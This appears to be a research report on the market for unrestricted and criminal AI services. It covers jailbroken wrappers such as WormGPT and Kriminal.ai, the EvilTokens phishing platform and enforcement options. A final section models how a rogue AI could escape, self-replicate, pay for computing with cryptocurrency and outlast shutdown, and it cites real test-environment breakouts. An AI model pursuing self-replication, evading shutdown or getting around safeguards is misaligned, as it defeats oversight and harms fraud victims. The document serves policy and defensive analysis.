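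*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its planned adult mode on hold indefinitely in March, after objections from employees and investors. The investors worried that the commercial benefit did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, which suggests that they did not expect the adult mode to be very lucrative. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

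Other companies allow sexual content. IBTimes UK's *What Is Chatgpt's Adult Mode?* names Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and refers to smaller tools. Services such as Venice.ai still sell uncensored role-play, so Grok has not taken the whole market, but their survival does not show how many customers it took. Lawful supply can also bring new harms, as when people used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people. No lawful company can compete for customers who want sexual material about children, and if other customers moved to lawful companies, these customers would make up a larger share of the remaining market.

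Security research offers a different test because companies can check who is asking. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks. They could use a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests than the standard version, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

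Access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model, is much narrower. The company released it in November, and only approved organisations in its highest access programme can use it. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives the model's price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. O'Shei objects that this favours companies with large security budgets over the independent programmers who maintain free software. Those programmers can still use weaker models, including unrestricted ones.

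Enrolment in such a scheme does not measure how many customers unrestricted services lost, because a researcher who joins may previously have used an ordinary chatbot and put up with its refusals. An analyst would have to ask new members what they used before and whether they still use it. The scheme also can't satisfy people who want privacy, since OpenAI checks members' identities and monitors their use. If the scheme draws researchers away from unrestricted services, a larger share of the remaining customers will be criminals, and closing those services will do less harm to lawful users.

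### What would be needed to estimate an elasticity

Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs estimated a price elasticity. Both recorded what services charged, but not how sales responded when a price changed. Researchers could estimate that response from random discounts or from a price rise at only one of two similar services.

With data from one seller, researchers would probably measure demand for that seller's product rather than for unrestricted AI, and the same problem arises with data from a single drug dealer. To measure the wider demand, they would need to follow the customers who left, which is difficult when some switch to a model on their own computer.

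Free substitutes should make demand for any paid service more elastic than demand for drugs, so the drug range of −0.5 to −1 would be the wrong one to use. But attachment could make demand for role-play less elastic, because a customer who leaves may lose a character and months of conversation. Huxiu mentions a Maoxiang user who spent almost 1,000 yuan (about $140) in three months. The most a fraudster will pay depends on how much the tool earns him. If it brings in an extra $1,000 a month, he has little reason to stop using it when the price rises from $50 to $100, unless a free tool works as well.

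Some indirect evidence suggests that people use unrestricted AI more when it is easier to set up. On GitHub, the number of new applications using unrestricted models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs found that growth accelerated in mid-2025, when installing these models became easier. Several months later, the number of new modified models jumped from about 89 to 338 a month. The timing suggests that difficulty getting models to work had held people back more than a shortage of models. But AI was improving and spreading throughout this period, which could explain much of the growth.

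### What free alternatives do to a seller's price

A free model has a price of zero, so a percentage change in its price is undefined. Its users still need time to set it up and a computer that can run it, and they may get worse answers. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the repositories it counted held models sized for laptops and home graphics cards. These models are much smaller than the best ones.

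Let V be what a customer thinks a paid service is worth each month, W what a free model is worth to him, and h the trouble of running the free model. As long as the free model is worth the trouble, the most he will pay is

Highest price = V − W + h

Suppose a customer values the paid service at $40 a month and the free model at $30, and would pay $12 a month to avoid the trouble of running the free model. He will pay up to $22 for the service, so he subscribes at $19.99. If better software cuts the $12 to $4, his limit falls to $14 and he cancels. A seller with 1,000 such customers would lose his entire monthly income of $19,990, although all of them would still be using unrestricted AI.

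Some sellers have survived this competition. Of the 52 websites Lin and colleagues studied, 18 sold credits and 19 sold subscriptions, even though they ran on models anyone could download. The remaining 15 were free. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study, found that sellers of criminal services also often repackage models without safeguards and charge for access. Their customers pay mainly for convenience.

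On criminal forums, sellers also compete with volunteers. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned models without safeguards. Twenty promoted applications, such as the criminal chatbot WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users taught people to set up their own alternatives for free.

Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million tokens for one of its uncensored models, while OpenAI charges $20 for GPT-6 Cyber, which still has safeguards against misuse. The difference suggests that customers pay much more for ability than for the absence of refusals. Many people can supply a small model that doesn't refuse, so competition keeps its price low, but very few companies can supply one that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. A criminal seller who obtained such a model could charge far more than the cost of running it, at least until an open-weight model matched it. WYSU cites an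 estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Removing free models from public websites could therefore help the sellers who charge. In the example, if the free model became harder to find and the trouble rose from $4 back to $12, the customer would again be willing to pay $19.99 a month.

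## Judging whether enforcement works against sellers of unrestricted AI

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model for free, so people who sell unrestricted AI have to offer convenience or a better model. Sellers began advertising on criminal forums in 2023. Several services have since closed, and in September 2026 Microsoft and the British police acted against one of the most expensive. These cases give some idea of what a seller can and can't replace.

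### What sellers offer

Many sellers run a wrapper, which is a website or chat account that passes customers' requests to another company's model and resells the answers. Others run an open-weight model on computers they own or rent. Some resell ordinary AI service accounts, which they may have stolen or bought cheaply.

A wrapper stops working if the model's developer cuts off its access. A seller with an open-weight model needs only hosting and a way to take payments. An account reseller needs a steady supply of new accounts, because AI companies close the ones they catch.

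*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a lively trade in resold accounts on criminal forums. Many buyers have reached the usage limits on their own accounts and want a cheap premium one, while others want help evading a ban. A resold account normally has the same safeguards as any other, so this trade is a poor measure of demand for AI that doesn't refuse.

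### The first sellers

*Malla* covers the trade's first year. Its researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 criminal AI services among them. The first advertisement appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August. Most services charged a monthly fee of up to $199, but DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages.

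The researchers got two services as free samples and bought seven others. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access, so sellers cheated them in three of ten purchases. Other customers complained of similar treatment. Ten purchases are too few to establish a rate, but fraud on this scale would add a lot to the full price. If three in ten payments of $100 buy nothing, a buyer who keeps trying new sellers until one delivers will spend an average of $143. The extra $43 goes to criminals, unlike time spent searching for a dealer.

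WormGPT's income shows why revenue is a poor measure of how useful these services are. Two cryptocurrency addresses linked to it received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month, in 84 payments averaging $337. But the researchers paid WormGPT and got nothing, so an unknown part of this income may have come from people who never used the product.

By March 2024, only four of the nine criminal services that the researchers had obtained still worked. The researchers attribute none of the five failures to the police. OpenAI's routine retirement of old models disabled WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which relied on them, and BadGPT and EscapeGPT became unavailable when their websites shut down. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so anyone who counted advertisements would have missed the closures.

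Warnings to lawful platforms achieved less. On Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people build and share chatbots, the researchers found 198 free chatbots that could produce criminal material. They alerted both companies in late 2023, but 150 of the chatbots, or 76 percent, remained available.

### How WormGPT outlived its maker

WormGPT appeared in June 2023 and ran on a free model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The journalist Brian Krebs soon identified its creator. WormGPT closed in August 2023, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and *Malla* reports that the seller blamed media pressure.

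The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original service ended. Websites selling WormGPT were still open in June 2024. That October, a user of the criminal site BreachForums advertised a new WormGPT built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2025, another user offered one built on xAI's Grok. The security company Cato Networks examined both and concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models. All they needed from the original creator was the name, which journalists had made famous and which he, as a criminal, couldn't sue to protect.

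Customers have some reason to trust a drug seller's username on a darknet market because it is attached to his reviews. The name WormGPT had only publicity behind it, so a swindler could use it as easily as someone with a working product. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how much of the original trade recovered. If the first seller had 200 customers and his imitators found only 40, the name would have survived even though four-fifths of the trade disappeared. Nobody has published customer numbers that would settle this.

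The two later versions would also need different responses. The Grok version relied on access that xAI could withdraw, although a Cato researcher quoted in The Record expected a game of cat and mouse. Mistral could not cut off the other seller, because anyone who has downloaded Mixtral can keep running it.

### Kriminal.ai and Luciferus

Kriminal.ai operates on the open web and is listed on Google. Subscriptions run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an analysis by the security company ThreatDown, found that the service has no model of its own, despite its advertising. The website's code names Grok as the main model, and the chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the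 link to Claude as less certain, because the chatbot did not confirm it and the code doesn't show how Kriminal.ai got access.

The site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. ThreatDown could not verify either number, but if both are accurate, the average user had sent only about eight messages. At the advertised rate of 10 cents each, all the messages would have cost a total of $1,840. Subscription income could be higher, since subscribers also pay for messages they don't send. Still, such light use looks more like curious visitors trying the service than a large group of criminals relying on it.

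Luciferus appears to depend less on other companies. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum in August. The seller claims to have built his own large model. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that he uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, closing an account at an AI company would not stop him. The cheapest version of Luciferus produced code when Sophos requested simple malware, but the researchers did not run it.

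### The action against EvilTokens

EvilTokens sold a more complete criminal business. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month, or $7,500 for the first year. The platform helped them trick employees into giving access to their email accounts. Its AI tools then searched the messages for invoices, payments and people worth impersonating. Criminals had previously spent days or weeks on this work, and the platform did most of it in minutes. Customers could presumably justify the price because a single diverted payment might cover it.

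Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranks EvilTokens among the leading services for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or access. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations since February 2026. In September, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit security group for the health sector, obtained a court order against it. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 web addresses. London police arrested two men on suspicion of offences related to fraud and money laundering, then released them on bail while the investigation continued.

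The operation also involved OpenAI, the internet company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. After the booter seizures described earlier, an operator could often return within days at a new address. The people behind EvilTokens would also have to restore their AI access and payments, and two alleged operators are under investigation. Their software is probably easier to replace. Investigators concluded that AI had written most of it, so a competitor could presumably build something similar without much programming skill.

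There is little evidence of what happened next. In *Эксперт ARKTIS*, a post on a Russian security company's blog, Antipov (2026) mentions that the research group VMRay Labs detected residual EvilTokens activity in November, but doesn't say how much. The activity might have come from a revived platform, from a few customers who kept copies of its tools, or from accounts that criminals had already broken into.

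EvilTokens customers may also have switched to another brand. Before the takedown, Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* described a control panel called ARToken that shared infrastructure with EvilTokens. EvilTokens traffic could fall just because customers moved, so anyone checking for recovery should count new compromises that use the same method, whichever brand the criminals bought from.

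A takedown can have a more lasting effect, as it did with Tycoon2FA, another phishing service, which Microsoft disrupted in early March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), the number of phishing messages linked to it fell by 15 percent in March, 22 percent in April and 74 percent in May, a combined decline of about 83 percent. Because the largest drop came two months after the disruption, other causes may have contributed. EvilTokens was growing during the same months, and some of Tycoon2FA's customers may have moved there.

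### Deepfakes and fake nude images

The Manhattan District Attorney has seized 12 sites for deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. To find out how many visitors gave up on deepfakes, an investigator would need the same kind of comparison with rival sites as for booters. That comparison would miss anyone who switched to ordering images through a messaging app.

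Some of the demand comes from people who can't or won't make the images themselves. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 advertisement that offered a fake nude image of any woman for $1, or 90 for $75. They take the apparent popularity of such services as a sign that safeguards worked to some extent. If every mainstream image generator had produced these images on request, few people would have paid a specialist.

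In early 2026, many users got sexual images of real people from Grok without having to find a criminal seller, pay him and trust him to deliver. Hughes and colleagues argue that a product that lets any untrained user make such images does more harm than one that takes a lot of effort to misuse. On this argument, one decision about a popular product could matter more than closing a dozen specialist sites. However, the specialists would keep their most determined customers even if a large company tightened its rules, and only action against those sellers could address that remaining demand.

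### What criminals tell each other about AI

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether criminals find these tools useful. They used a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. A search for terms related to AI produced 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and selected 3,203 to read closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others.

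Researchers found plenty of interest in criminal chatbots but little evidence of use. Most people who discussed them were asking for free access, speculating about the future or complaining that the code didn't work. After closing his service, one seller conceded that customers could get similar results elsewhere for free. Interest in these products declined from early 2024. The many requests for free access suggest that a count of interested people would greatly overstate the number willing to pay.

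Criminals who already knew how to program saved time with ordinary AI tools, mostly on routine tasks. Beginners got little from these tools because they could already buy or download ready-made attack software, and they often didn't know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. The clearest uses were in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even there, AI did not always raise profits. Scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead.

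The researchers later extended the search to July 2026 and read a further 575 discussions. The total number of discussions had grown by 79 percent in seven months, to 175,290, which suggests rapidly rising interest unless the archive had also added more forums or older posts. Criminals were now widely using Claude for general programming, as lawful companies were, but beginners still struggled. More fraudsters were also exploiting the demand by offering Claude subscriptions that they never delivered.

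Safeguards seem to have made misuse take more time and effort. From late 2024, forum users complained that methods for getting past them were hard to find and usually failed within a week. If finding a method takes two hours, a user who needs a new one every week spends almost nine hours a month searching, compared with an average of 20 minutes a month if each method lasts six months. Some users switched to open-weight models, but found them slower and less capable.

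The archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it may miss the most professional criminals. People who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a major change would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. Their argument is persuasive for methods that thousands of criminals might use, but less so for a small group that sells to selected customers. EvilTokens sold through the messaging app Telegram. Its case supports the finding that AI helps criminals mainly with tedious work, but shows that automating such work can do serious damage.

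### Why security companies see a different picture

Security companies describe a faster-growing threat. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports that the security company Resecurity saw a notable increase in criminals using DIG AI, an unrestricted assistant, in late 2025. ThreatDown concludes that AI has made sophisticated attacks easier and the criminal trade harder to disrupt. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* presents Luciferus as a way for less skilled people to enter cybercrime.

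These companies sell protection against the threats they describe. On its page about Kriminal.ai, for example, ThreatDown tells readers they have six months to prepare and invites them to manage their employees' use of AI. This doesn't make its examination of the code less reliable, since other researchers could check the same code. But claims about rapid growth need numbers from before and after, and Help Net Security gives none for DIG AI.

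Security companies see attacks that never come up on public forums. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro youve got this* studied attackers who used AI and found that safeguards accomplished little. In one case, a refusal did not end the attack because the attacker moved to an unrestricted model and finished the task there.

Evidence from attacks that safeguards fail is compatible with forum evidence that they deter people. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an AI model, 950 give up after it refuses, and 50 find another way. An investigator who examines only the resulting attacks will see safeguards fail in all 50 cases, although they stopped 95 percent of the people who tried. Forum researchers are more likely to come across the people who gave up. To estimate how many attacks safeguards prevent, an analyst would need records of both groups, and AI companies are best placed to collect them.

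### Using illicit prices to measure safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of illicit services could indicate how well some safeguards work. They had fake nude images in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to text. In a competitive market, price stays close to cost, so sellers charge more when better safeguards force them to spend more time and money getting forbidden results. If a mainstream product starts giving those results to everyone, specialists' prices should collapse because customers have no reason to pay them.

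Price alone can be a poor measure of enforcement because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a seller charges $1 for an image that costs him 30 cents to generate, so safeguards and the other burdens of illegality account for 70 cents. A year later he charges 80 cents, but generating an image costs only 5 cents. The price has fallen by 20 percent, but the part due to those burdens has risen to 75 cents. Researchers should therefore track the gap between the illicit price and the cost of producing the same thing lawfully.

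| Service | Period | Model behind it | Advertised monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | Open-weight | €109 |
| BLACKHATGPT | 2023 | Unknown | $199 |
| Later services using names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT | Up to 2025 | Grok, Mixtral and others | €60 to €100 |
| Kriminal.ai | 2026 | Mainly Grok | Free to $99 |
| Luciferus | 2026 | Possibly Qwen | $22 to $75 |

These prices suggest that unrestricted AI has become cheaper, but they don't show that safeguards have weakened. Free models have improved since 2023, which limits what anyone can charge for a service built on them. The products also differ. Kriminal.ai's cheapest subscription includes only about 200 messages, and a seller with an open-weight model may not have to get around a company's safeguards. The best comparison would track the prices of wrappers around one developer's model, minus what that developer charges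 lawful customers.

Researchers would also have to buy the services to check that they are real, because a swindler who delivers nothing has almost no costs and can undercut everyone. Even genuine sellers may advertise different prices in different places. Luciferus costs $35, $55 or $75 a month on the forum, but each plan is about 37 percent cheaper on its website. Someone who recorded the forum price one month and the website price the next would wrongly conclude that the price had fallen sharply.

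### Choosing where to apply pressure

| Target | Who can act | What the trade can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Police and courts | Another seller copies the product or its name |
| Hosting | Hosting companies and courts | Move to another host |
| Payments | Payment companies and exchanges | Use another processor or cryptocurrency |
| Accounts and model access | AI companies | Open new accounts, change developer or use an open-weight model |
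| Release of a new model | Its developer | Use older models or wait for another developer's release |

Arresting sellers works best when few others could run the same business. Many people could have run WormGPT, but perhaps few could run a platform like EvilTokens, which needed customer support and people who understood payment fraud. Prosecutors may also have trouble proving what a seller intended. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a chatbot that reporters have linked to malware. Its creator says he built it for lawful security research and threatens to ban customers who use it for crime.

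Hosting and payment companies can act without proving a crime in court, but each sees only part of the business. Cloudflare can see visits to Kriminal.ai, while the site's payment processor sees only that someone has sent cryptocurrency. ThreatDown argues that relying on many companies makes the service resilient, because closing it would take separate complaints to about a dozen of them. But each of those companies could also interrupt the service. Payments seem a more promising target than hosting, since few booter customers switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed the booters' accounts, but Kriminal.ai already takes cryptocurrency.

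Closing a seller's accounts can hurt him even if he reopens within a day, because he may have to offer a worse product. In the earlier example, a customer who valued a paid service at $40 a month would pay no more than $14 for it, because he could run a free model worth $30 to him with $4 worth of trouble. If that service is a wrapper around a strong model and the seller must switch to the same free model after the AI company cuts him off, the customer will pay no more than $4, because the service now only saves him the trouble of running the model himself.

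Customers may still commit the crime with the weaker model, so misuse may fall less than the seller's income does. The benefit of cutting off the seller's access also shrinks as free models improve. If the best free model were as good as the one he had rented, losing access would have little effect on his business.

A developer can try to limit misuse before releasing a model's files, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 80 percent on a hacking test with this filtering and would have scored 90 percent without it, while the developer's previous model scored 30 percent.

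The change raises the new model's failure rate on the test from 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who moves from the old model to the new one still gains far more ability than the developer has removed. If the test reflects real attacks, the change makes the release less dangerous, but criminals can still do much more for free than they could before.

A model taught to refuse still has the ability it withholds. Removing the relevant training material avoids this problem, because a model can't provide what it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse. However, lawful security researchers also lose that ability, and the model's general programming skill may make up for some of the missing material. Criminals can also choose among open-weight models, so one developer's restraint helps only until another releases an equally capable model without the same restraint.

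## Testing whether rogue AI systems could live on this demand

Every seller in the previous section was a person or a service with a person behind it, who chose the model, kept the money and could switch everything off. A rogue AI selling for itself would have to do this work with no person in charge and earn enough to pay for the computers it ran on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such systems could appear soon, but acknowledge that none is fully self-supporting yet.

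They describe four levels of independence for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. At level 1, a person pays its bills. At level 2, the agent earns enough to pay them but depends on one host that can shut it down. At level 3, it sets up new copies faster than anyone removes them. At level 4, it also revises its own methods and code when conditions change.

Some agents already hold money. The chatbot Truth Terminal manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents rely on a single source of income, typically issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. Many may also be less independent than their promoters suggest. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* describes research on more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. Most of the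 platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, and people who bought the projects' tokens lost $191.7 million.

A business could pass gradually from human to AI control. Hughes and colleagues imagine a "crime gang in a box", software that automates a criminal business and is sold as a source of passive income. Its owner is still the seller of the service as long as he collects the profits and can turn the software off. If he goes to prison and the software keeps paying for its own server, nobody controls it any more, even though it never escaped from a laboratory.

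### Four premises

To live on the demand for unrestricted services, a rogue AI must be able to run without human help, win customers, collect their payments, and earn more than it spends on computing and hiding. An AI that fails at any one of these can't live on that demand, even if human sellers can.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined a broader scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). A developer first loses control of a model's files through theft, an open release or the model's own escape. Copies of the model then earn money, buy computing power and spread across hidden groups of machines. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

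METR's main example of income for a rogue AI was email fraud against companies. It calculated that a 5 percent share of this fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Fraud is a predatory crime, which needs victims rather than willing customers. METR's model therefore gives some reason to think a rogue AI could pay for itself, but little reason to think it would do so by selling unrestricted AI.

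### Running without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, created a set of 20 tests called RepliBench to measure the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

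The models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. A rogue AI would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

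Those results are more than a year old, and later research has focused on the copying stage. In 2026, the safety group Palisade tested whether several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could hack into other computers and copy themselves there. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI because it could spread to thousands of machines. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the test environments were unrealistically easy to hack, and that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports another objection, that a large model needs too many resources to spread like a worm, a small program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

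AI models have broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, then found a fourth, from January, in records its first search had missed.

These incidents make it harder to dismiss breakouts as science fiction. Hughes and colleagues do so, though they acknowledge that a few unreleased models had escaped test environments. But a system that breaks out may still be unable to survive elsewhere. Sourbut writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI systems have now broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, while full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

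A seller built on an open-weight model would not need to escape, because the model's files are already outside any company's control, but it would still have to run a business for months. Qu and colleagues consider reliability over long periods a central obstacle, because an agent builds on its own earlier work, so a small mistake can spoil what follows. The evidence suggests that AI systems can do many of the separate tasks involved, but not yet that they can keep such a business going unaided.

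### Winning customers

A rogue AI would enter a market that already has many human sellers. If it used an open-weight model, its customers could run the same model for free, which would limit what it could charge, as it does for human sellers. An escaped copy of a leading company's best model could charge more because it would have something scarcer to sell. But it would also need more computing power, and its developer would have a strong reason to look for it.

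Hughes and colleagues compare criminal businesses to start-ups with no major outside investors, no institutions to protect them from predatory competitors, and few reliable ways to learn what works. Their growth eventually stops as competitors use up the same opportunities. An AI seller would face these problems too. It would also lose the server it ran on if it ran out of money, whereas a human seller might live on savings through a bad month.

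The trade would suit an AI in some ways. Customers already buy from anonymous strangers, so they would have little reason to insist on seeing identification or meeting the seller. Hughes and colleagues identify dull work, such as administration and dealing with customers, as a key barrier to the growth of many criminal businesses. An AI agent could do much of that work at any hour.

Customers would still have to trust a rogue AI, and fraud is common enough among criminal sellers of AI that buyers have good reason to be wary of a new seller. The AI could offer free samples, as some human sellers do, but it would have to pay for the computing. If it moved to a new address after each shutdown, it might also have to win its customers back.

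### Collecting payment

Payment is probably the easiest premise to satisfy. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it without proving who they are. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) adds that users can obscure the origin of funds by passing them through services called mixers. Some companies that sell access to models or computing power accept cryptocurrency, so an AI might not need a bank account. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that software already makes financial transactions with no human involved.

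But a wallet does not make an AI independent. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reports that a survey by more than two dozen researchers rejected claims that cryptocurrency tools can make agents fully autonomous. The AI has to run on a machine, and the machine's operator can switch it off. Investigators can often trace payments, and an exchange can freeze money that passes through it.

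### What the income would rent

Large AI models run on specialised chips called GPUs, which companies rent out by the hour. On 28 November 2026, the implied rental price was $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's H100 and $9.52 for its newer B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At those prices, renting one chip continuously for a month, or about 730 hours, costs about $2,150 for an H100 and $6,950 for a B200.

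The table shows how many GPUs the incomes estimated earlier would rent if the seller had no other expenses.

| Source of income | Monthly income | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, if only the 183 known payers subscribed | $3,700 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Muah.AI, if 2.3 percent of users subscribed | $6,500 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| WormGPT, from recorded payments in 2023 | $16,000 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Muah.AI, if every active user subscribed | $280,000 | 130 | 40 |

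The last figure is more than 17 times WormGPT's income, but it is a ceiling that Muah.AI almost certainly never reached.

A very large open-weight model might have a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven would barely hold one copy of the model, and an eighth would provide more memory for running it. Eight would cost about $17,200 a month, which is more than WormGPT took in.

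A smaller model that fits on one H100 would leave almost $14,000 of WormGPT's income for other expenses. But it would probably be less able to run a business, and customers would have less reason to pay for it. A rogue AI could also use a large model to manage the business and a small one to answer customers, but it would have to pay for both.

The rental price depends on the buyer. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). WormGPT's income would have rented eight GPUs at the lower price or six at the higher one. An anonymous customer with no credit history would presumably pay at least the advertised price, if it could find a willing supplier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of GPUs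 to trying to buy drugs. Like a heroin user, a rogue AI might face a full price well above the money price.

A rogue AI could reduce its costs by paying a company to run a model for it. Qu and colleagues cite one model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $730 a month. Even the lower estimates of Muah.AI's income would cover that. However, the company could cut the AI off at any time, much as OpenAI disabled WolfGPT by retiring the model it relied on.

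These incomes could support a small operation, but probably not one that ran a very large model and also paid to hide and expand. Demand may have grown since 2023, but an AI seller's income would still depend on the share of customers it could take from human sellers and free models.

### How an AI seller's costs would differ

More than half of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 compensated sellers for the risk of prison and physical harm. An AI would need no such compensation. In the earlier smuggling example, sellers charged $62.50 a unit, of which $25 compensated them for punishment. An AI seller with the same other costs could break even at $37.50.

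The advantage would probably be much smaller in the market for unrestricted AI. Sellers rarely need to meet their customers, so they face little danger of violence, and many services have closed without an arrest. Compensation for risk is therefore probably a smaller part of the price.

| Cost | Human seller | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prison and injury | Wants compensation for the risk | Needs none |
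| Labour | Wants pay for his time | Pays for the computing that does the work |
| Replacement | Someone else must want the job | Needs money and a machine for a new copy |
| Identity | Can often use his own or a partner's | Must do without one or obtain one by deception |
| Seizure | Loses money and equipment but keeps his knowledge | Loses money and perhaps the copy itself |

Human sellers can also use AI to save labour. Suppose the computing needed to serve customers costs $3,000 a month, and an agent managing the business costs another $730. A human owner supervises the agent for 20 hours a month and wants $25 an hour, plus $1,000 a month for the risk of punishment, which brings his costs to $5,230. A rogue AI would spend $3,730 on the same computing, so it could undercut him by up to $1,500 a month. The human would be cheaper if the lack of a legal identity cost the AI more than $1,500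 a month in expensive hosting, lost accounts and extra precautions.

Replacement would also work differently. When police arrest a human seller, his successor must decide that the job is worth the risk. A copy of an AI can take over without being recruited or trained. But if an authority shuts down a rogue AI, its customers may switch to a human seller or a free model instead of another copy, so demand can persist without sustaining rogue AIs.

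Longer prison sentences would not deter the AI. If its goal was to keep operating, it might respond to the threat of shutdown by spending more on hiding, which would reduce its surplus. The threat of prison could still deter people from launching such a system or knowingly renting it a server. Authorities and companies could also seize its servers, close its accounts and freeze its payments, which does not depend on deterrence.

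### A simple condition for growth

The following formula is an illustration, not an estimate of how real AI systems would behave:

Copies funded per copy = monthly surplus × months before shutdown ÷ cost of a new copy

A copy's surplus is what it has left after paying for computing and hiding. The population grows if each copy funds more than one new copy before someone shuts it down, and shrinks if each funds fewer than one.

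Suppose a copy has a monthly surplus of $3,000 and survives for four months, and setting up another copy costs $10,000. Its lifetime surplus is $12,000, enough to fund 1.2 new copies. If enforcement halves its lifetime, it can fund only 0.6. Starting from 100 copies, after five generations there would be about 249 copies at the higher rate and about eight at the lower.

| Case | Monthly surplus | Months before shutdown | Cost of a new copy | Copies funded |
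|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,000 | 4 | $10,000 | 1.2 |
| Shutdown comes twice as fast | $3,000 | 2 | $10,000 | 0.6 |
| Hiding costs $1,000 more a month | $2,000 | 4 | $10,000 | 0.8 |
| New accounts and machines cost $5,000 more | $3,000 | 4 | $15,000 | 0.8 |
| Copying is cheap, but shutdown comes twice as fast | $3,000 | 2 | $1,000 | 6.0 |

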